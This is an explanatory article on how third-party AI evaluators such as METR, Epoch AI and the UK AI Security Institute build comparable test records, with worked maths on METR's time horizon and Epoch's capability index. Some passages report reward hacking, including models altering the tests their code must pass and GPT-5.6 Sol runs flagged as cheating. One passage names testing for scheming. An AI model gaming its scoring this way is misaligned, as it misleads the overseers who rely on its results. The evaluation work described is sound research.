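# How third-party AI evaluators build lasting evidence and set de facto standards

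## What third-party evaluators are and what lasting evidence requires

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system it neither developed nor is buying. Evaluators measure what a model can do, how it behaves when nobody directs each step, and whether its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) run similar tests themselves, usually with better access, but they also stand to gain from a favourable result. Companies, forecasters and lawmakers now also rely on the outside results. Some evaluators have tested enough generations of models to maintain a standing evidence base, a versioned body of test results that can be compared across successive models.

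### First, second and third parties

The term "third-party" comes from the older field of conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out the field's international vocabulary. Testing is first-party when the provider of the object does it, second-party when someone with a user's interest in the object does it, typically a purchaser, and third-party when the tester is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A carmaker that crashes its own cars does first-party testing, a rental firm that tries out a model before ordering a fleet does second-party testing, and an independent crash laboratory does third-party testing.

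Under a note to these definitions, work that an outside body does on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers give outside evaluators access to non-public information mostly through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and how developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Developers often report such work in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and safeguards at release. Some testing that a system card presents as external may therefore be closer to first-party than the label suggests, and a reader who has not seen the contract often cannot tell.

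Governments do not fit neatly into the scheme of first, second and third parties. ISO/IEC lists consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties because they represent users. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from NIST, the US agency for measurement and standards, puts government in a fourth category. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts governments as third parties. The AI field mostly follows that usage, which does little harm unless the government is testing a model in order to buy it.

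### Who the evaluators are

Five of the best-known evaluators are non-profits:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how much AI agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions on a computer, can do without human help, and whether they might take actions that no human intended. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a statistical fit predicts that a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.
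- SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology that bears on biosecurity, and whether they refuse dangerous requests.
- Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* names deception, manipulation, mental health and child safety among the risks it wants to evaluate.
- Epoch AI runs benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and gathers other people's results into one database.
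- The ARC Prize Foundation sets puzzles that people can solve and that AI systems, when the puzzles come out, mostly cannot.

Four are companies:

- Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers and users do not share. Older descriptions list it as a non-profit. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor (a charity that takes legal and financial responsibility for a project) to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By then it had already raised money from investors and begun to build monitoring products.
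- Irregular tests what models can do in hacking, and how well they and their surroundings withstand attack.
- Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance.
- Artificial Analysis compares models on ability, speed and price.

Two of the evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST and tests mainly for capabilities relevant to national security.

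### Where the field came from

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher there. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and that she would be more comfortable pressing for safety from outside. She started alone, as part of the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit unrelated to ARC Prize, and the team took the name ARC Evals. It first studied whether a model could self-replicate by earning money, acquiring computing power and using it to run more copies of itself.

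The team looked for the prompts that produced the best performance, supplied useful tools and, where it could, trained the model further on the necessary skills. Researchers call this elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test. If a model falls far short of the dangerous ability even with all this help, it will probably not reach it alone after release. Testers could not conclude this from a low score if they had made only a weak attempt at elicitation.

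ARC Evals applied the approach to GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI's system card reported that the model was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. It also reported that the team had tested earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and not the final model. Pre-release testing has had this gap between the tested and released versions ever since.

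ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, according to Business Standard, and it separated as METR that December. The British government's testing team began work as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. The institute reported that in its first year it published results for four large language models and ran several pre-release tests. People expected much more from evaluations than the methods could deliver. Soon after METR's split, its policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME, "The evals are not ready."

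The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have a separate and older history. François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019, without tying it to any company's release schedule, and he and Mike Knoop were still paying for the whole ARC Prize effort themselves in 2024.

### Evaluation, benchmark and audit

An evaluation is a test designed to help answer a question, such as whether a model could help a novice handle a pathogen. NTI (2026), a security non-profit that helps convene a working group on biological evaluations, distinguishes four things an evaluation may examine: the underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the change in people's performance when AI helps them. Evaluations of each support different conclusions, and NTI adds that none of them directly measures biological risk.

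Two of SecureBio's tests show why this distinction matters. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert on tests of expert knowledge. That result is evidence of what the model knows, but little evidence of what a customer could extract from the finished product. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, measured refusals, among other things. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse over 90%, and it responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts. These results are evidence about safeguards that nobody could work out from the knowledge scores.

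A benchmark is a reusable test. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) defines it as software that takes an AI model as input and returns one or more metrics. Its core is usually a task suite, which is a fixed set of tasks, with scoring rules, given to every model. A company can cite a benchmark in a launch announcement, and a government can use the same benchmark in a risk assessment. The group that runs a test may not be the group that built it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes four ways evaluations are developed: by public institutes alone, by public institutes with contractors, by outside groups on grants, and by AI companies. Tests developed in any of these ways can be run by others. When a developer runs an independent group's benchmark on its own model, the result still comes from the developer.

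An audit checks claims and conduct against criteria. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. Their frontier AI audit does both, against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor might check whether the company really ran the tests in its system card and followed its own rules when the results came in, which no benchmark can show. Apollo Research has championed one proposal for getting the access an audit needs, the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

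None of these is a certificate of safety. AISI considered the science too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and said they provide a snapshot.

### What makes results accumulate

An evaluation result becomes part of a lasting record only if people can compare it with later results. The first obstacle is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be recalling answers that it appears to work out. Epoch AI warns of this for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with it. Publishing the details of a run adds to the risk, since later models may be trained on them, and a fully open test soon stops being a useful measure. Epoch AI therefore puts its logs behind a CAPTCHA, and for FrontierMath,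 its hardest mathematics benchmark, it shows the models' working on only ten public questions. These restrictions leave outsiders less to check, and if a test were fully secret, they would have to take the results on trust.

The protocol has to stay fixed as well. It covers the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop during a test (some evaluators call it a scaffold). Small differences in protocol can change scores substantially. Anthropic claimed 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt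 and the temperature (the setting that governs how random a model's output is). Scoring rules can also distort results. One model averaged 15% on the same benchmark, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it kept giving its answers in the wrong format.

An invented example shows how a changed harness can pass for a better model. Suppose an evaluator has a suite of 100 computer tasks. Last year it ran model A in a harness that cut every attempt off after 30 commands, and A solved 40 tasks. This year it rebuilt the harness to allow 200 commands and a file for notes, then ran the new model B, which solved 55. A chart of the two published scores shows a gain of 15. The evaluator then runs both models both ways:

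| | Old harness | New harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 52 |
| Model B | 43 | 55 |

In either column, B leads by 3 tasks, which on a suite of 100 could easily be luck. The other 12 came from the new harness, which let attempts finish that the old one had cut short. In real cases, a new harness may help a newer model more than an older one. B's lead then depends on the harness, and no single number measures how much better B is.

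Evaluators also can't keep the same harness forever, because a setup that suited last year's models may hide what this year's can do. AISI's open problems include how much effort to spend on eliciting each model individually and how that effort affects comparisons between models. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later counts. AISI guards against this by using separate tasks for tuning and testing.

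Even a clean, stable test eventually reaches saturation, when the best models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, and by early 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation already expected its successor to last less time. Epoch AI added a harder set of mathematics problems as MATH Level 5 neared saturation. If each replacement starts a new scale, its results can't be compared directly with earlier ones, so evaluators look for a scale that will outlast any one test. The usual choice is a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. METR's time horizon uses one, and new tasks can be added to the suite as long as someone measures how long they take people. But a baseline also depends on who is tested and under what conditions. AISI mentions whether participants have internet access, how much time they get, what they earn for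 doing well and how expert they are.

When the tasks, the harness or the scale changes, evaluators need to run the older models on the new version, as with model A in the example. AISI periodically reruns its automated suites on publicly available systems for this reason. Evaluators can't always do this. Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run itself, so its series has no entry for Google's PaLM, which it lists as deployed only internally. Once a developer withdraws an old model, evaluators can't compare it with newer models on later versions of the test.

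Lasting evidence also requires a record of changes. Errors turn up in questions, answer keys and code, and a reader who finds two different scores for one model needs to know which replaced which, and why. Epoch AI publishes its task definitions and has said it plans to link each run to the exact version of the code used. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. On a smaller scale, METR explains in a footnote on its introductory page that it removed finding new cybersecurity exploits from a list of things AI systems will probably be able to do, because they can now do it.

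### De facto, formal and legal

A method with such a record is usually at most a de facto standard, even though it can start to look official. A de facto standard is one that many follow because others use it, although no standards body or law has adopted it. AISI wrote an open-source program called Inspect to run its evaluations, and Epoch AI now runs its own benchmarks on it without being required to. The ARC Prize Foundation has openly sought this status, and its plan for 2025 was to make ARC-AGI a standard for academia, policy and industry.

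A formal standard is a written specification that a recognised body adopts through its own procedure. For example, an ISO committee prepared the ISO/IEC vocabulary, and the European standards body CEN approved it on 2 May 2020. The national standards organisations of 34 countries then had until December to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can choose whether to follow it unless a law or contract makes it binding.

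A legal requirement is an obligation that a state can enforce. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the makers of particularly powerful models to test them for safety. Officials still have to decide which tests satisfy such a requirement, and they tend to look first at what evaluators and companies already do. Brundage and colleagues call such early norms "soft law" and expect them to shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically demand.

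## Repeated task tests: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known record of this kind. METR introduced it in March 2025, with results for models going back to GPT-2 (2019), and has since added models, replaced tasks, moved to different software and corrected its statistics. One revision cut a model's published figure by more than half.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases the measure on the observation that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge that any single step needs. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a fair guide to how hard it is for a model, and METR found that this time strongly predicted whether models succeeded. A scale in minutes and hours also has no maximum, so it can include both GPT-2 and a model from 2026.

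### How METR makes a measurement

The tasks come from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning research problems that people work on for about a day. The third source is a set of very short software tasks, included so that the weakest models can complete something. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks, in 79 families of related tasks, in the version of the suite that METR used through most of 2026. The easiest tasks resemble looking up a fact, and harder ones require a working function or a trained classifier. Each task has written instructions, a field for the solution and a program that scores it.

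METR pays people to do the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with each new measurement, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Around four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does and suits a scale on which each doubling counts as one step. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and it used a value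 supplied by an expert.

METR starts with elicitation. It tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a harness (sometimes a commercial one such as Anthropic's Claude Code) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then freezes the setup and, like AISI, scores the model on a separate set of tasks, which is larger.

The model attempts each task six times independently, within limits on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. About 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

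Part of that time goes into checking for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit from the scoring program without doing what the task required. For example, a model might alter the tests its code has to pass. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide which runs to re-score. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

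### From successes to hours

For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^β. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the observed successes and failures. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, because ten variants of one problem provide less information than ten unrelated problems.

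The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. At p = 0.8 the odds are 4, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386. Solving for t gives:

t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

Take a model with h = 240 minutes and β = 0.6. Then 1.386/0.6 is 2.31, and 2^2.31 is about 4.96, so the 80% horizon is 240/4.96, or about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
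| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Real curves can be flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.4. A model with the same 50% horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes, and most users would find it far more dependable.

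In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI and that a chart requiring only 50% success does not address it. METR replies partly that horizons at very high success rates are hard to measure. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be about 71 seconds. Measuring it would require a great many very short tasks, for which good human times are hard to get, and a few tasks with faulty scoring could decide the result. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. That is a reasonable guess, but users still have no figure for the length of task a model can complete almost without fail.

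METR calculates its 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a new sample of task families, tasks and runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizon estimates. It shows how much the estimate might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

### What a horizon does not mean

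The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than as a 1,000-hour task.

A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first version of the series. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people evidently accounts for only part of what makes it hard for a model. Trying again would help a user mostly on the tasks with mixed results.

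METR also rejects reading the horizon as a share of jobs, as if an eight-hour horizon meant that AI could do any day's work. Its contractors start each task without background, like a new hire, and someone who knew the project could often finish sooner. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when their work was scored holistically instead of automatically. The same gap appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks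 was 46% in October.

### Changing the tasks without losing the series

By late 2025 the original suite was running short of hard tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of its tasks took contractors eight hours or less and that frontier models could already complete many of them.

METR released version 1.1 of the series in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had written to run its tests, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a substantially different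 harness, and some had never been near the frontier. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, of six models:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

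The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but they fell for older models and rose for recent ones, making the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated annual growth from about 4.6 times to about 6.9 times. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, though METR had to carry over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

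METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both programs to separate the two effects. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and o3's horizon dropped from 94 minutes to 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same in the two programs, at 116 and 119 minutes. The software therefore can't account for o3's rise in the table. METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

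METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. If so, version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity under the same name. METR considers the new suite better and the shift worth accepting. Still, a reasonable choice of tasks was enough to shorten the estimated doubling time by a fifth, so anyone who quotes a doubling time from the series should give the version and the starting year.

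On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The formula suggests why such a mistake might affect recent models most. If a penalty makes the slope β too small, the curve is too flat. For a model that succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long.

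### The human times and the shape of the curve

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact, although it may be the average of two or three successes or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals grew by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who give up on a task are often those who would have needed longest. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background of people who do such work every day. These two biases have opposite effects on the horizons, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

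The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. The analysis comes from a pseudonymous forum post, and AI wrote most of the code, but the code is public and the result has a simple explanation. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR's best contractors took the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and progress would look slower than it was. For example, if the measured time were proportional to the true time raised to the power 0.9, a true doubling time of 100 days would be measured as 111 days. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

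Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for a given model by the same amount, whether the step is from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models and estimated its shape from METR's data. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curve also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's line did.

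In the middle of the chart, METR's estimates rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Most of that gain lies in the flat region, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates, and the trend appears only when someone plots the resulting horizons against time.

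METR has also defended its choice of an exponential trend line. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity as it nears a fixed date). METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and without one cannot estimate from the data where the levelling would come. These are good reasons to prefer an exponential to the alternatives, but they don't establish that the growth rate is constant. A steady exponential would have the same doubling time from any starting date, but version 1.1 gives 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. Either growth has sped up or the shorter periods are misleading because they include few models.

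Other critics object to the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. All of them can be scored by a program, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes. He also says METR's human sample is very small and biased towards its own peers, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR concedes most of the point about the tasks, and its own warnings about jobs are close to Witkin's conclusion. His argument is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the whole series, because models can still be compared with one another on the same artificial tasks. A small or unrepresentative human sample could easily make the hours wrong by a factor of two, but it would distort the trend only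 if its bias changed with the length of the tasks.

### The sixteen-hour ceiling

To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and others that it mostly fails. By February 2026 it was running out of the harder tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, explains the wide interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

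The upper end of that interval is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference that would take about 16 months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. The lower end is also close to METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which was released less than three months earlier. Lee therefore warned that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Cotra did not take either the 12-hour figure or the old trend at face value. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours. In March, after seeing the task results and other examples of long software projects, she thought more than 100 hours was likelier, and doubted that METR could build enough tasks to measure a time horizon that long.

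The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. Version 1.1 used measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

Marcus points out that the models had outgrown the suite only at the 50% level. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so METR could still measure it with tasks of moderate length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview. The 80% figure is therefore safer for comparing the strongest models of that period, although most headlines use the 50% figure.

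### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR said the figures were not robust.

Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives one in between. The lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, which was released in February. The other two are far above the 16-hour limit METR had announced a month earlier.

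The formula shows why a scoring rule can matter so much. A hypothetical model with a β of 0.4, about the slope that Opus 4.5's two horizons imply, has a horizon of 16 hours if it succeeds on half of its 16-hour tasks. If reviewers accept another quarter of its 16-hour runs, its success rate there rises to 75%, and with the same slope its horizon becomes about 107 hours. Near the top of the suite, a decision about a few dozen runs can change the measured horizon more than a year of progress does.

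None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a run with cheating as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. If models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, leaving those runs out makes the remaining tasks too easy. The time horizon measures ability, and a run in which the model cheated gives little evidence of ability either way. To avoid misleading readers, the entry for a model that cheats often has to be a range with the scoring rule beside it, which a chart of single points cannot show well.

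### The November 2026 update

METR published its next large revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It covers abilities of public models that bear on AI research and development, which the full title also describes as "getting harder to measure". The update introduces a second generation of tasks, TH2, which METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. It reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), which is between version 1.1's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

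Longer tasks let a suite measure longer time horizons, but the human times are harder to measure. Four attempts at a task that takes two working weeks would take 320 hours of skilled labour, and some of those attempts would fail. A suite of such tasks therefore has to rely more on estimates of difficulty. The reported rate is close to the earlier ones, which gives some reassurance about the trend but less about the hours themselves, for the reasons identified in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

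METR also added tasks that call for judgment, partly because the original suite favoured work that a program can check. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best where a program can recognise them. Progress on tasks a program can check may therefore be weak evidence of progress on work like choosing a research direction.

In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly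 below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful to METR. Either way, the models had improved but had not shown that they could take over this part of METR's work.

Ratings like these do not convert into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects it will remain hard to establish trends on tasks without a clear check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised how the field measures AI, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

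In March, Cotra had also questioned whether very long tasks exist in the sense the measure requires. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. They can split up a month-long software project, and will usually finish it sooner than one person would. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a horizon of 1,000 hours would add little information. Cotra doubts that this fully holds, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who never see the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. METR's existing human times come from people working alone, so this would require new baselines.

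## Indices and leaderboards that link many tests

METR's scale depends on how long tasks take humans, and those times are scarcer and less certain for longer tasks. An evaluator can also calibrate tests against one another. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If enough models take both an old test and its successor, their scores show how much harder the successor is, and the evaluator can place every model that took either test on one scale.

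The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out its method, which resembles the item response theory examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has full rights over the index, which now uses 41 benchmarks.

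### How a new test joins the scale

The formula predicts a model's score on a test:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores alone.

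Take two tests with a slope of 0.1, an old one of difficulty 130 and a new one of difficulty 150:

| Model's capability | Old test (130) | New test (150) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 155 | 92% | 62% |

In practice an evaluator sees only the percentages and has to work backwards, using C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α. Suppose the evaluator already knows that the old test's difficulty is 130. A model that scores 73% on it must be 10 points higher, at 140. The same model scores 27% on the new test, so the new test must be 10 points above the model, at 150. A newer model that never took the old test scores 62% on the new one, which puts it at about 155.

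The model run on both tests is the only link between them. Without it, a score of 62% would fit a capability of 155 and a difficulty of 150 exactly as well as a capability of 205 and a difficulty of 200. Running more models on the new test alone would not show which pair is correct.

One linking model is enough in this example only because the slope is given. For a real new test, the evaluator must estimate both difficulty and slope, which requires at least two linking models of different capability. Suppose a second model, already placed at 148, scores 45% on the new test. Log-odds then rise from −1 to −0.2 over the 8 points between the two models, so the slope is 0.1 and the difficulty is 150. Real scores are noisy, and more linking models average out some of the noise.

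The linking scores also need to come from the middle of the curve. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, and the difference between 1% and 2% corresponds to 7. On a test of 100 questions, a single lucky answer could produce either difference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues required only that a model have results on at least four benchmarks. They fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They suspected that their estimates for the newest benchmarks were too high, because few models had yet done well on them.

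Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI puts two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, at the same difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to that difficulty, and it saturates sooner.

### Why old values move

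The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty. They also stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

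Every other value can change, because Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A new result for one model may alter the estimated difficulty of a test and, through it, the estimated capability of models that nobody has retested. If later links put the new test in the example at 152, the model at 155 moves to 157, even though its scores have not changed.

The shifts can be small. An earlier Epoch AI page lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, and the 1 September 2026 edition lists it at 153.06. New data may not be the only cause, because Epoch AI had also replaced the paper's least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Anyone quoting an index value should give its date, just as anyone quoting a METR horizon should give its version number.

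### The series so far

These are some of the values in the Epoch AI edition of 1 September:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
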